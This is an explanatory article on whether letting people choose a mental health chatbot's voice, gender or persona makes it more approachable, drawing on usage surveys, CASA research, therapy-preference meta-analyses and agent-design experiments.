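# Choosing the voice, gender and persona of a mental health chatbot: does choice make it more approachable?

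## What users can choose and how approachability is measured

A conversational agent, or chatbot, is software that talks with people by text or speech. Some companies make chatbots specifically for mental health, but many people take their worries to a general assistant such as ChatGPT instead. Both kinds have a persona, the character the chatbot presents through its name, gender, age, role, manner and sometimes a voice and face. Designers usually set the persona in advance, but some products let the client choose part of it. A client is a person who uses an agent or sees a therapist for help with mental health.

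Someone who has been depressed for months and decides to tell a chatbot about it might first have to choose from several voices, some female-sounding and some male-sounding. Choosing might make the chatbot easier to approach, trust and confide in. It might also have no effect, or add a small obstacle for someone who was already hesitant.

### How many people confide in chatbots

Estimates of how many Americans use AI for their mental health vary a lot, mostly because pollsters ask different questions. KFF (2026), a US health policy organization, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026. It found that 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, including 28% of those aged 18 to 29. Much of that use was looking up symptoms or comparing treatments. Only 9% of adults had talked through personal concerns with an AI as they would with a companion. *Americans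 and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30, the share was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

Larger numbers come from wider definitions or narrower populations. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) describes a survey in which 27% of adult internet users in the US had significant emotional or social interactions with AI, including roleplay and advice on big life decisions. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported a study in which nearly a third of generative AI users had turned to it for support or coping advice. Avi Blizovsky (2026), on the Hebrew science site Hayadan, explained that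 the sample was 584 AI users in Israel, which leaves out people who never use AI, and that the share reached 47% among those in severe distress. About one in ten American adults seems the best current estimate for confiding in a chatbot, as opposed to looking things up.

An easier first step might matter most for men, who account for nearly 80% of suicides and are half as likely as women to seek mental health treatment of any kind, according to WFSU News' *Will AI chatbots help more men seek mental healthcare?* (2026). The gap looks smaller with chatbots, which 8% of men and 11% of women used for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026). Men are also more likely to use chatbots every day (27%, against 20% of women). That alone could explain the smaller gap, so it may not mean that men find a chatbot more approachable than a therapist.

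A friendlier voice would probably not win over most people who avoid chatbots. When Pew asked people who use no chatbots why they stay away, six in ten named lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than one in five cited fear of judgment. That question covered chatbots for every purpose, so it may understate the fear of judgment among people who would be disclosing depression. Among people KFF surveyed who used AI for any health purpose, 36% gave feeling more comfortable looking things up privately as a major reason, compared with 65% who wanted a quick answer. Use also does not imply approval. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 49% of adults under 30 thought chatbots hurt people who rely on them to ease loneliness.

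### What there is to choose

A voice menu combines several choices. Voices differ in pitch, pace and how soft or bright they sound, and in the gender, age and accent that listeners hear. An agent may also have a face, from a static drawing to an animated "digital human". The agent's role is a separate choice, since the same woman's voice could be used for an expert who explains and advises, a peer who talks as an equal, or a coach who sets small tasks and follows up on them. The client may also choose between typing and talking, which itself affects what people say.

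In practice, these features often change together. Switching voices on a menu can change pitch, pace, accent and apparent age at once, so a client who prefers the second voice may not care about its gender. Role is easier to isolate because a designer can rewrite the script without changing the voice.

Who chooses the chatbot's features also matters. In customization the user chooses them, while in personalization the system chooses them using data about the user. A designer or experimenter chooses an assigned persona. Two more terms come from research on human therapists. Gender matching gives clients a therapist, or an agent, of their own gender, while preference accommodation gives them the treatment or kind of therapist they say they want. The two can conflict, for example when a woman would rather talk to a man.

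For a long time, most products had a female voice or persona and offered users little choice. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites a 2019 count in which around 70% of voice assistants had only a female voice. *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (Adewumi, Liwicki and Liwicki, 2022) also reports more female than male chatbots among 100 that included research systems, Facebook Messenger bots, contest winners and commercial assistants such as Siri and Alexa.

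General assistants have since given users more choice. In 2021 Apple stopped giving Siri a female voice by default in English and began asking new users to pick one. In September 2024 OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's set to nine voices, each with a name and a short description (Spruce was "calm and affirming") but no gender label. Replika, a companion app, has gone further, letting users choose their companion's gender, looks and relationship to them, such as friend or mentor. The best-known apps made for mental health instead gave every user the same character. Woebot, which shut down in mid-2025, was a small robot, and Wysa is a penguin.

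### How a voice signals gender

Two physical properties largely determine whether a voice sounds male or female. One is pitch, the rate at which the vocal folds open and close. In ordinary speech, a man's vocal folds typically vibrate at about 85 to 155 hertz (cycles per second) and a woman's at about 165 to 255 hertz. Some people fall outside these ranges, and everyone's pitch varies within a sentence.

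The other is resonance. The throat and mouth form a tube that strengthens some frequencies and damps others, and a shorter tube resonates at higher frequencies. For a plain tube closed at one end, the lowest resonance is the speed of sound divided by four times the tube's length. Sound travels at about 350 meters a second in warm, moist air, so a man's 17-centimeter vocal tract gives about 515 hertz and a woman's 14.5-centimeter tract about 600. The tongue and lips shift these values in real vowels by reshaping the tube, but the resonances are still about 15 to 20% higher in the average woman than in the average man.

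Designers of synthetic voices can set pitch and resonance separately. Raising only the pitch of a male voice tends to make it sound like a man speaking in a high voice. Raising the resonances as well makes it sound like a woman to most listeners. Melody, pace and word choice also make a voice sound more masculine or feminine.

Listeners make this judgment about machines because they make it about every voice. People sort strangers by gender and age before most other things, and a lifetime of hearing human speakers has taught them to associate certain sounds with certain bodies. *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant's Gender* (2025), a study of follow-up calls to new mothers in China, cites earlier work in which a voice's gender cues shaped listeners' stereotypes even after they had learned that the AI was neither human nor gendered. Listeners tended to associate male voices with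 competence and female voices with warmth.

### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, a Stanford communication researcher, and his colleagues proposed that people carry such habits over to machines, an idea they called "computers are social actors" (CASA). *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* (2025) explains that, on this view, people relate to computers differently from cars or toasters because computers can mimic human intelligence. According to *How Can I Help You?*, the pitch of a synthetic voice was enough for participants to see a computer as "female" if the voice was high or "male" if it was low. In a 1997 experiment by Nass, Youngme Moon and Nancy Green, people took lessons from a computer that spoke in a woman's or a man's voice. They rated the female-voiced computer as more knowledgeable about love and relationships, and the male-voiced one as more knowledgeable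 about computers.

The best-known CASA experiment used no voice. It tested whether people are polite to computers in the way they are to each other, since someone who asks "how did I do?" gets kinder answers than a third party who asks about that person's performance. Nass's team had students take a lesson from a desktop computer, which presented 20 facts about American culture, tested them with 12 questions, told every student that 8 answers were right and then praised its own teaching. Ten students then rated the computer on the same machine, and another ten answered identical questions on an identical computer next door. The students were politer when the computer they were rating was also the one asking, giving it an average of 5.6, compared with 4.5 on the other machine.

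Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reran the experiment with 132 people, using the original scripts. Both conditions averaged 5.7. A sample of that size had a good chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, far smaller than the one Nass's team reported. Heyselaar attributes the original effect to novelty. In the early 1990s even people who used computers daily mostly wrote documents and e-mail on them, and a machine that commented on their performance was strange. Heyselaar also suggests that people today may assume that all computers share their data, and so may have been equally polite in both rooms.

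Looser replications with other devices have had mixed results, as have later tests of the gender effect. A rerun of the tutoring task with 85 American students and modern synthetic voices found no effect of the voice's gender on recall or on any rating, though students judged voices with a Spanish accent less competent and less helpful. In other recent experiments, people still liked female assistants more and thought male ones more competent.

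The strong form of the theory, that everyone automatically and permanently reacts socially to every computer, looks wrong. The weaker form could still be true, because the failed replication used a silent machine that called itself "this computer" and avoided "I". A chatbot that talks about someone's depression in a warm human voice supplies nearly every cue the experimenters removed. Still, designers can no longer assume that today's clients hold a stereotype measured in 1997.

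### The ladder from preference to recovery

Approachability is how easy it feels to start talking to an agent and to come back. Nobody has a direct measure of it, so researchers use related measures, which can be roughly ranked by how close they come to what a depressed client needs.

| Rung | Usual measure | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | Asking which persona people want, or recording which one they pick | Whether they like it in use |
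| First impression | Ratings of warmth, competence and comfort after a clip or a short chat | Whether the impression lasts |
| Bond and trust | Questionnaires after one or more sessions | Whether the client confides anything |
| Disclosure | Stated willingness, or the length and intimacy of what people actually say | Whether saying it helps |
| Continued use | Logs of sessions, active days and dropout | Whether people return out of benefit or out of need |
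| Symptoms | Standard scales before and after, against a comparison group | Whether the persona made the difference, or something else in the app |

Questionnaires about a user's relationship with a chatbot mostly come from psychotherapy, where "therapeutic alliance" means that client and therapist agree on goals and tasks and share an affective bond of liking, trust and closeness. A common short form of the Working Alliance Inventory has twelve items, four each for goals, tasks and bond. Separate scores are useful for chatbots because a pleasant voice could plausibly raise the bond score without changing agreement on goals or tasks. For depression, the usual scale is the PHQ-9, which has nine questions about the past two weeks, each scored from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 27.

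Different measures of approachability can give different results in real data. Heyselaar describes a study in which people chatted with a social chatbot over three weeks. They began with enthusiasm, but their ratings of its intimacy and likability fell with each conversation. Ratings taken only on the first day would not have shown this decline. Trust is hard to interpret for a different reason. In the KFF poll, 62% of people who had used AI for mental health advice trusted it to give reliable mental health information, compared with 16% of those who had not. Using it may build trust, or people who already trust it may be more likely to try it, and a single poll can't separate the two.

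The gap between what people say and what they do is widest for self-disclosure, which means telling the agent personal facts, thoughts or feelings. KFF found that 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information they give to AI tools. Yet 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded such information, and most of those who uploaded it were also concerned. People who say they are unlikely to share may still share a good deal later, so transcripts deserve more weight than stated willingness.

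Continued use is also hard to interpret because a client may come back every evening either because the conversations help or because of emotional dependence, which means feeling a need for the agent and distress when it is unavailable. The usage log is the same in both cases. Only outcomes at the top of the ladder can distinguish them, and some trials do measure those outcomes. *Effects of Emotional Expressiveness of a Female Digital Human* (2021), for instance, a randomized trial, measured loneliness and stress as well as closeness and perceived support. But the agent was female for everyone, so the trial could test how expressive she should be, not whether participants would have done better with a persona they chose.

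## The case for letting clients choose

People differ in whom they can talk to about personal problems, and their reasons are often private. A depressed woman may want a female voice because she had a good experience with a female therapist, or because a man once hurt her. Someone who grew up never discussing family matters with the opposite sex may find it hard to start now, even with a machine. A designer who has never met these clients doesn't know their reasons, so supporters of client choice conclude that the designer should offer a few voices and let clients choose.

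Writing about human therapists in *Working with Client Preferences in Counselling and Psychotherapy*, Cooper and Norcross argue that asking clients what they want respects their autonomy. They want therapists to convey the message "I am the expert on therapy and you are the expert on you." They add that asking protects clients from assumptions the therapist hasn't noticed making. In their example, a white male counselor who never asks a Pakistani woman about her preferences may end up imposing European, male assumptions on her.

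Some clients want a particular treatment, such as cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), which works on habits of thought and action. Some want particular activities, such as homework or having the therapist take the lead. Others want a certain kind of therapist, such as an older one or a woman. A chatbot's voice and gender correspond to preferences about the therapist. Its role is closer to an activity preference, since a coach and a peer do different things in a conversation. Researchers have studied treatment preferences far more than the other two kinds, so their results provide limited evidence about voices.

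In *Psychotherapy Preferences of Laypersons and Mental Health Professionals*, Cooper, Norcross and colleagues (2019) asked 615 mental health professionals what they would want as clients, and put the same questions to two groups of laypeople, one of 228 and one of 1,305. Laypeople wanted the therapist to direct the sessions more than the professionals did, by 0.92 standard deviations in the first group and 1.43 in the second. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average.) They also wanted less emotional intensity. Therapists who go by their own taste will therefore tend to misjudge clients in a consistent direction. Chatbot designers could misjudge them in the same way, and are less likely to notice because they never see the client's face.

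Even a therapist who sees the client's face can miss a preference. Schweitzer, Schaffler and colleagues (2025), in *Gendered dynamics in outpatient psychotherapy*, interviewed five Austrian women and, separately, their male therapists. One woman said she would rather have had a female therapist, because she trusted women more and was used to discussing difficult things only with them. Her therapist thought she had no problem with men. Another patient had seen female therapists before and chose a man this time to get a different perspective. Assigning every woman a female therapist would have met only the first patient's preference.

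### What software can offer that a clinic often can't

Therapists can adapt their style to a client but can't change their age or gender, and many clinics have few therapists to choose from. Women make up 80% of psychologists in Australia, 77% in the UK and 65% in the US, according to *Does Therapist Gender Matter When Working With Men?*, an article from the men's health charity Movember. A man who wants a male therapist may have to wait or give up. A chatbot can offer him a male voice immediately, and he can change it the next day if it doesn't suit him.

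Choosing a chatbot's voice from a menu may also be less awkward than asking for a different therapist, because the choice offends nobody. Cooper and Norcross point out that clients often defer to professionals for fear of looking ignorant or rude, and asking for a different therapist means turning down a real person, sometimes to that person's face.

One weakness in the comparison with human therapy is that a therapist can discuss a preference with the client before acting on it. When therapists object that what clients want may not be what they need, Cooper and Norcross reply that therapist and client should decide together. They describe a client who wants warmth and reassurance but would gain more from learning to tolerate anxiety in relationships. A settings menu doesn't allow that discussion, which probably matters little for a voice but could matter more for a role, if a client who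 avoids everything difficult chooses the undemanding friend over the coach.

The other weakness is that a therapist's gender can matter to clients because it suggests shared experience, which a chatbot doesn't have. One of the Austrian patients said she would talk differently about sexuality and menstruation with a woman, who might have faced the same problem herself. Clients could still feel familiarity and ease with a chatbot, since those feelings depend on their own history. But they would feel a sense of shared experience only if they reacted to the voice as though a woman were behind it, and people's social reactions to machines are less dependable than researchers thought in the 1990s.

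### What a met preference is worth

The most cited numbers in favor of choice come from human therapy. Swift, Callahan and colleagues (2018), in *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy*, pooled 53 studies with more than 16,000 clients. Clients who got the treatment or conditions they preferred had better outcomes than those who did not (d = 0.28). Clients who did not get their preference had 1.79 times the odds of dropping out.

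The first number, Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores on the PHQ-9 depression scale have a standard deviation of five points, a d of 0.28 is 1.4 points on a scale that runs to 27. If scores follow a bell curve and we draw one client at random from each group, the client whose preference the therapist met would be doing better about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if preferences made no difference. That is a small effect, but achieving it takes little effort if a question at the start is enough.

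An odds ratio compares the odds in two groups, here the number of people who drop out divided by the number who stay. If 20 of every 100 clients with a met preference drop out, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.79 gives odds of about 0.45 for the other clients, so about 31 of every 100 drop out. In this example, dropout is about a third lower among clients with a met preference. Cooper and colleagues describe the same odds ratio as clients being "almost half as likely" to leave early, which overstates the difference unless dropout is rare.

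Windle, Tee and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Patient Treatment Preference With Dropout and Clinical Outcomes*, found a very similar figure for dropout. They pooled 29 articles on randomized trials, covering 5,294 adults with a mental health diagnosis. Those who received their preferred treatment had 0.62 times the risk of dropping out, which would reduce 31 dropouts to 19. Receiving a preferred treatment was also associated with a stronger therapeutic alliance (d = 0.48), although the plausible range was wide (0.15 to 0.82). The researchers found no significant association with depression, anxiety, remission or satisfaction.

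This pattern is fairly encouraging for an argument about approachability, because supporters of choice hope that clients will feel closer to the therapist and keep coming back. It is less clear whether those clients also recover faster. *The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes* (Johnson, Radunz and colleagues, 2025) found an effect on depression across 18 studies, but it was smaller than Swift's (d = 0.17, or less than one point on the PHQ-9 under the same assumption). The paper's odds ratio for dropout was also smaller, at 1.46.

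Part of the difference may come from the kinds of trials each team included. In some trials, people who refuse random assignment get the treatment they want. They may be more determined or better informed than other participants, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of choice, and Johnson and colleagues left such trials out of their pooled figures. In a more common design, researchers ask all participants which treatment they prefer, assign everyone at random, and compare those who happened to get their preference with those who didn't. People who don't get the treatment they asked for may be disappointed and try less hard or give up sooner, which widens the gap between the groups even if getting a preferred treatment has no added benefit.

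A third design is the only one that tests choice directly, because it randomly decides who gets to choose. Nine of the 30 studies in Johnson's review used it, too few for a separate pooled estimate for depression. An earlier review that Johnson and colleagues describe, which mixed mental health with pain and similar conditions, found a slightly larger effect in such trials (d = 0.27) than overall (d = 0.18). Disappointment is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect. But it may explain part of it, which should make designers cautious about applying these numbers to chatbots, since someone who opens an app and hears a single voice has not asked for another and been refused.

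### How little of this concerns the therapist's gender

Very few of these trials seem to have varied who the therapist was. In 24 of the 30 studies that Johnson and colleagues reviewed, patients chose either between medication and psychotherapy or between two forms or elements of psychotherapy. Windle's review was designed to examine preferred treatments. Cooper and colleagues say that research on preferences in general has mainly been about treatments.

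Swift and colleagues checked whether the benefit depended on the type of preference and found that it didn't. This gives some support to the case for choice, but when most studies fall into one category, a comparison between categories can easily miss a real difference. Choosing between pills and weekly conversations also changes what happens to the patient far more than choosing between two voices that read the same script.

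A survey of patients provides better evidence on gender. In *Patient preference in psychological treatment and associations with self-reported outcome*, Williams, Farquharson and colleagues (2016) analyzed questionnaires from 14,587 people in treatment at 184 National Health Service services in England and Wales. About 30% said their therapist's gender was important to them, compared with 73% for appointment times and a little over half each for the venue and the type of treatment.

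The odds of caring about the therapist's gender were 1.7 times as high for women as for men, and about half as high for patients over 75 as for those aged 18 to 24. Gay, lesbian and bisexual patients were more likely to care than heterosexual patients, and Asian and mixed-ethnicity patients were more likely to care than white patients. Services met this preference less often than any other. Of the patients who cared about the therapist's gender, 58% said they had not had enough choice, compared with 18% of those who cared about appointment times.

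Patients also rated whether the treatment was helping them cope. The results for gender and for type of treatment look different:

| Share who agreed that treatment helped | Therapist's gender | Type of treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Had no preference | 86% | 85% |
| Had a preference and enough choice | 87% | 91% |
| Had a preference and too little choice | 68% | 60% |

Patients who cared about the type of treatment and had enough choice did better than those who didn't care. For gender, the two groups did about the same. If these figures reflect a real effect, a choice of gender mostly prevents harm to people who would otherwise end up with someone they can't talk to. That group was about one patient in six, and the rest would notice little difference, so the average benefit across all patients would look tiny even if it was large for those who needed it.

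The figures may not reflect a real effect, though. Patients answered all the questions at once, so those whose therapy was going badly may have decided in hindsight that they had too little choice. Among patients who wanted more choice of appointment times, only 65% said treatment helped, slightly fewer than among those who wanted more choice of therapist gender. An inconvenient appointment seems unlikely to do more harm than a therapist the patient can't open up to, so general discontent probably explains a good part of both gaps.

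A smaller problem is that only 19% of the people who received the questionnaire returned a usable one. Another is that Williams and colleagues asked whether patients had enough choice, which is slightly different from whether they got the gender they wanted. A woman who hoped for a female therapist, had no say and got one by luck could reasonably have answered either way. The results also don't conflict with the usual finding that sharing a gender with the therapist makes little difference to outcomes, since many clients don't want a therapist of their own gender.

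*Men's preferences for therapist gender* (2021) draws on an online survey of 2,002 Australian men aged 16 to 85. Movember, whose researchers took part, reports that 60.5% of them had no preference, 19.1% preferred a male therapist and 20.4% preferred a female therapist. Among those who preferred a man, 46% said they felt more comfortable opening up to one and 26% felt that men understood them better. Among those who preferred a woman, 69% cited women's empathy and the ease of opening up to them, and 15% felt less judged.

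Some traits did predict which gender of therapist men preferred. Men who identified more strongly with traditional masculinity were more likely to want a man, while men with severe depression more often wanted a woman. These findings conflict for a designer trying to reach severely depressed men with traditional views. Men whose therapist matched their preference were more satisfied, and those whose therapist did not reported feeling "less manly" in therapy. That result has the same weakness as the British one, because the men were looking back on therapy they had already judged.

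### Which agents people pick

Surveys about therapists can't show what people do when an app gives them a choice. The most detailed record of that comes from Clemson University in South Carolina. In *Impact of Conversational and Animation Features of a Mental Health App*, Six, Schlesener and colleagues (2025) followed 209 college students who used a CBT app called AirHeart for two weeks. A "virtual coach", a human figure on the screen, led the lessons. Before the first lesson, each student chose a masculine or feminine coach and then adjusted its face, body, hair and clothes.

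Altogether, 84% of students chose a female coach, but about 80% of the students were women, so this is weaker evidence for the appeal of female agents than it seems. All but three of the women (98.2%) chose a female coach, while 31 of the 39 men (79.5%) chose a male one. Both nonbinary students chose a female coach. The paper's table of participants lists 168 men and 39 women, but it appears to swap the two, because the total of 175 female coaches is correct only if 165 of 168 women, 8 of 39 men and both nonbinary students chose one.

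Two weeks later, the researchers asked the students why they had chosen their coach's gender. Of the 206 who gave a usable answer, 160 (77.7%) mentioned trust or comfort in talking to that gender about mental health, and 89 (43.2%) mentioned being able to relate to the coach, with some mentioning both. Several answers closely fit the argument for choice. One student gave a reason that no designer could have known: "my previous therapist was female and it felt more comfortable". Nearly half the students made the coach look like themselves, and another 37% modeled it on someone they knew, such as a friend, a parent or a therapist.

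These choices show which gender students preferred better than how strongly they preferred it. AirHeart made students choose a masculine or feminine coach, with no option for those who didn't mind. In England and Wales, about 70% of patients had no strong preference about their therapist's gender, and the same may have been true of many of the Clemson students. A woman who slightly preferred a female coach counts the same as one who would have deleted the app if given a male coach. Students also explained their choices after two weeks of use, so some may have come up with reasons for choices they had made without much thought.

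In rural South Africa, users' choices were much less predictable. Ntinga, Musiello and colleagues (2022), in *The Feasibility and Acceptability of an mHealth Conversational Agent*, tested a text chatbot that guided 120 adults through an HIV self-test in isiZulu. During the session, 21 of them tested positive. HIV testing involves counseling on a subject that many people find shameful, though it is not treatment for depression. Users first chose one of four counselors from photographs of a younger man and woman (aged 18 to 25) and an older man and woman (aged 35 to 50). The older counselors wrote formal isiZulu, and the younger ones mixed in English.

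Of the 59 women, 43 chose a female counselor. Of the 61 men, 34 chose a male one, which is close to an even split. Ntinga and colleagues conclude that both sexes were more likely to pick someone young and of their own sex. That describes the women well, but among the men, 16 chose the young man, 18 the young woman and 18 the older man. The researchers had expected the participants, nearly all of whom were under 35, to prefer a young counselor, yet 41% chose an older one. Some said that age brings wisdom. Others may have liked the formal language or the photograph, since participants could not choose these separately from age.

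The counts from the two studies make it possible to work out how often a simple rule would have given people an agent they did not pick:

| Rule a designer might follow | Clemson students | South African adults |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone a female agent | 16% | 42% |
| Give everyone a male agent | 84% | 58% |
| Give everyone an agent of their own gender | 5% | 36% |

(The last row leaves out the two nonbinary students.) At Clemson, a designer could have replaced the menu with a question about the student's gender and predicted the student's choice 19 times out of 20. In South Africa, the same rule would have been wrong for more than a third of users. A single fixed persona would have done even worse there, because only 45 of 120 people chose the most popular counselor, the young woman. The best practical argument for a menu may be that a designer can't know in advance which of these populations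 a new app will attract. The argument is strongest for men, whose choices varied a lot both within and between the studies.

It also assumes that the voices on offer are good. *Assessing Synthetic Voices for Mental Health Chatbots* (Amorese and colleagues, 2023) reports a study at Ulster University in which 40 people in Northern Ireland rated six synthetic voices, three female and three male, of varying quality. Some of the listeners were mental health experts and the rest were living with depression or anxiety. On average, they preferred female voices to male ones and high-quality voices to poor ones. Quality seemed to matter more than gender, though that comparison is tentative with so few listeners and voices. The average preference for female voices also doesn't mean that every listener preferred them.

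The Clemson students' complaints also support this. Of the 170 who suggested improvements, 102 mentioned the robotic voice or manner. They had already chosen the coach's gender, face and clothes, but those choices had not made up for how it sounded. A designer with a small budget might do better to buy one excellent voice than six mediocre ones, although good synthetic voices have become much cheaper since these studies, which makes the trade-off less severe.

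None of the app studies shows that choosing helped anyone. In South Africa, 79% of participants said that testing with the chatbot was much better than testing with a human counselor, but all of them had picked their chatbot counselor, and they also valued the privacy and speed. At Clemson, students' average depression scores fell from 6.35 to 5.5 over two weeks on the PHQ-8, the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. The researchers randomly varied whether the coach moved and whether it took spoken answers or only talked, but every student customized the coach. Because no group used a ready-made coach or went without the app, the fall could have come from the lessons, the choice or the passage of time. To test the effect of choice, researchers have to withhold it from some people, as the Clemson team did with an earlier version of the app in a trial published in 2022.

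## The case for a voice chosen by the designer

Clients differ, but a designer can still decide against offering a menu of voices. Most of the therapy patients in England and Wales, and most of the Australian men, had no strong preference about their therapist's gender. For people like them, a single voice that testers found clear and kind would probably work as well as one they chose themselves.

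A menu also means that clients have to make a decision at a bad moment. Indecisiveness is one of the symptoms doctors use to diagnose depression, and someone who opens an app after weeks of hesitation may not want to compare voice samples first. The samples may also mislead, because a lively voice that sounds attractive for five seconds could become tiring while the client is describing a bereavement. A designer can listen to each voice for hours, including in the most important conversations, such as one with a client who mentions suicide.

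Designers who assign the voice can also find out which one works best. Suppose an app gives each new client either a calm older voice or a bright young one at random. On average the two groups will be alike in every other way, so any difference in how many come back must come from the voice or from chance. If clients pick their own voices, those who choose the older voice may be older or more depressed than those who choose the younger one, and the designer can't tell whether the voice or the clients made the difference.

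Such tests need a lot of clients. Suppose 40% normally return for a second session and the designer wants to detect a rise to 42%. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs 16 × p(1 − p) / Δ² clients, where p is the average return rate and Δ is the difference between the groups' rates. That is about 9,700 clients per voice. Academic experiments on voices rarely have more than a few hundred participants, but a popular app could reach that number within weeks. However, counting return visits can't separate benefit from dependence. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI measured dependence directly in a four-week trial.

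The winner of such a test is also only the best voice on average. If voice B raises the return rate from 40% to 45% among four-fifths of clients and lowers it from 40% to 30% among the rest, the overall rate rises to 42% and the designer adopts voice B. Among the rest, a quarter of those who would have come back no longer do. Checking the results separately for men, women and different age groups might reveal the problem, but not if the minority shared only a private history, such as having been hurt by a man.

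### Matching the client or sounding like a carer

A designer has to start with some voice before any data come in. One possible rule is to match the chatbot's gender to the user's, relying on the similarity-attraction effect, the tendency of people to like others who resemble them. In *Client-therapist dyads and therapy outcome*, Schmalbach, Albani and colleagues (2022) explain how this might work in therapy. Men and women learn different ways of handling feelings and relationships, so a man may assume from the start that a male therapist will understand him.

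Some of the classic evidence, however, concerns attitudes. *Exploring the Effects of User-Agent and User-Designer Similarity in Virtual Human Design* (Feijóo-García, Wrenn and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which students read a stranger's answers to a questionnaire and liked the stranger more when they agreed more with the answers. A voice reveals gender within a second but little about opinions. Matching by gender therefore assumes that clients treat a shared gender as a sign of a shared outlook.

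The alternative rule is to give everyone a warm female voice, because people expect care from women and may carry that expectation over to machines. *Research on the Impact of an AI Voice Assistant's Gender*, the Chinese study of follow-up calls to new mothers, cites an experiment in which people preferred female robots for healthcare and male robots for security work, even though the robots had identical abilities.

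Women get a female voice whether the designer gives every client a female voice or matches the voice to the client's gender. The two rules differ only for men and for nonbinary clients, whom neither a male nor a female voice matches. An experiment with only female participants therefore can't show which rule is right, even if the female voice does much better than the male one.

### Experiments that assigned the agent's gender

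The Chinese study is such an experiment. Online, 385 women who had given birth within the past two years listened to an automated hospital call of about 80 seconds and answered its questions about their health and care. The researchers used one speech program to make a male voice pitched at 120 hertz and a female voice at 210 hertz, and randomly assigned each woman one of them. They also varied the script, so that the assistant gave only basic information in one version, added facts in another, and expressed feelings and opinions in a third.

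On seven-point scales, the women rated the female voice warmer (5.78 against 5.49) and more competent (5.90 against 5.77). The paper's test statistics imply effect sizes (d) of about 0.40 for warmth and 0.21 for competence. The competence result goes against the stereotype linking competence to male voices. The researchers suggest this is because mothers may expect a woman to understand their needs after a birth. Changing the script affected warmth nearly as much as changing the voice. The version with feelings and opinions scored 5.79, compared with 5.56 for the plain one.

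The voice's gender had no significant direct effect on how willing the women were to disclose information, but the researchers see an indirect effect. Women who found the voice warm or competent also saw more benefit in answering, and those who saw more benefit were more willing to disclose.

The coefficients in the researchers' model suggest that this indirect effect should be about 0.27 standard deviations. A rise of one standard deviation in warmth goes with a rise of 0.55 in perceived benefit, and a rise of one in benefit goes with a rise of 0.82 in willingness, so the effect of warmth through benefit is 0.55 × 0.82, or 0.45. A similar calculation for competence, which also goes with lower perceived risk, gives about 0.45 too. The voice's effects on warmth and competence are 0.40 and 0.21, so the total is 0.40 × 0.45 + 0.21 × 0.45, or about 0.27.

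An experiment of this size would detect an effect that large about three times in four, so not finding one casts some doubt on the indirect route but doesn't rule it out. The route also depends on correlations, because the researchers randomized only the voice and the script. A woman in a good mood may have given high scores to everything.

*Counseling Chatbot Design* (2024), from Yonsei University in South Korea, tested a chatbot for intake interviews, the first conversations in which a counselor asks what has brought someone in, with users of both sexes. The study varied the chatbot's gender, its personality and whether it had a visual cue. The chatbot's gender had no effect of its own on self-disclosure or companionship, while the visual cue reduced both. But men and women preferred different chatbots, and equal and opposite preferences would average to zero even if the chatbot's gender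 mattered to everyone. This is a reason to doubt that one voice suits both sexes.

Feijóo-García and colleagues ran a larger study in two parts. In the first, 481 computer science students at the University of Florida designed a "virtual human", an animated talking figure, to support the mental health of someone similar to them. Of these students, 73% gave it their own gender (90% of the women and 62% of the men). Matching the agent to each student's gender would have given 27% of them an agent of a different gender from the one they designed, compared with 47% if everyone had been given a female agent.

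However, the instruction to help someone "similar to them" probably pushed the students toward agents that resembled them. When they explained their choice of voice, fewer than 10% said it was like their own, while about half mentioned comfort and over 40% said it suited the face. Among Indian students, 81% put the Indian woman's voice in their top four, but only 30% ranked it first. Two-thirds of the students made the agent more than five years older than themselves.

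The second part tested whether these preferences made a difference. At least four days later, 240 of the students watched an agent talk for up to four minutes about keeping a gratitude journal, a daily or weekly list of things to be thankful for. The researchers randomly gave 153 of them the agent they had designed and 87 a generic female agent with a British accent, which none of those 87 had picked. Afterward, the students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they intended to keep a journal. Those with the generic agent averaged 4.32. Those with their own agent averaged 4.11 if it began by describing its designer and 4.20 if it did not.

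The generic agent's small advantage could easily be due to chance, but the averages also make it unlikely that the students' own agents were better by more than about 0.2 standard deviations. This is the best result so far for designers who want to choose the voice, because a single agent based on earlier research did as well as 153 custom ones. But the students only listened to a short talk, so the experiment can't show which agent they would have confided in. The generic agent was also female, and a generic male agent might have done worse.

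The same group obtained different results in another 2024 study. Hackney, Zangari and colleagues (2026) cite that study in *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* as evidence that people are more inclined toward wellness practices when the agent and its designer are close to them in gender and age.

### Why the results disagree

Researchers often use a single voice for each gender, which makes it hard to tell a gender difference from a difference between two particular voices. Hackney and colleagues had this problem when they cloned the voices of four people, an introverted and an extroverted speaker of each sex, and played one of the two pairs to each of 388 Georgia Tech students. Listeners heard a difference in extroversion between the two female voices but not between the male ones, even though the men had scored at opposite ends of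 the personality scale (1 and 7) and the women were slightly closer together (2.35 and 7).

Female voices may convey personality better, or the introverted man's noticeable Southern accent may have confused listeners. The study used one voice of each kind, so it can't separate these explanations. It also offers little support for matching by personality. Male students tended to hear the first voice as similar to themselves, but the correlation was only 0.15, or about 2% of the variation in ratings. Hackney and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which matching a virtual human's vocal extroversion to the listener's had no effect on a mental health intervention.

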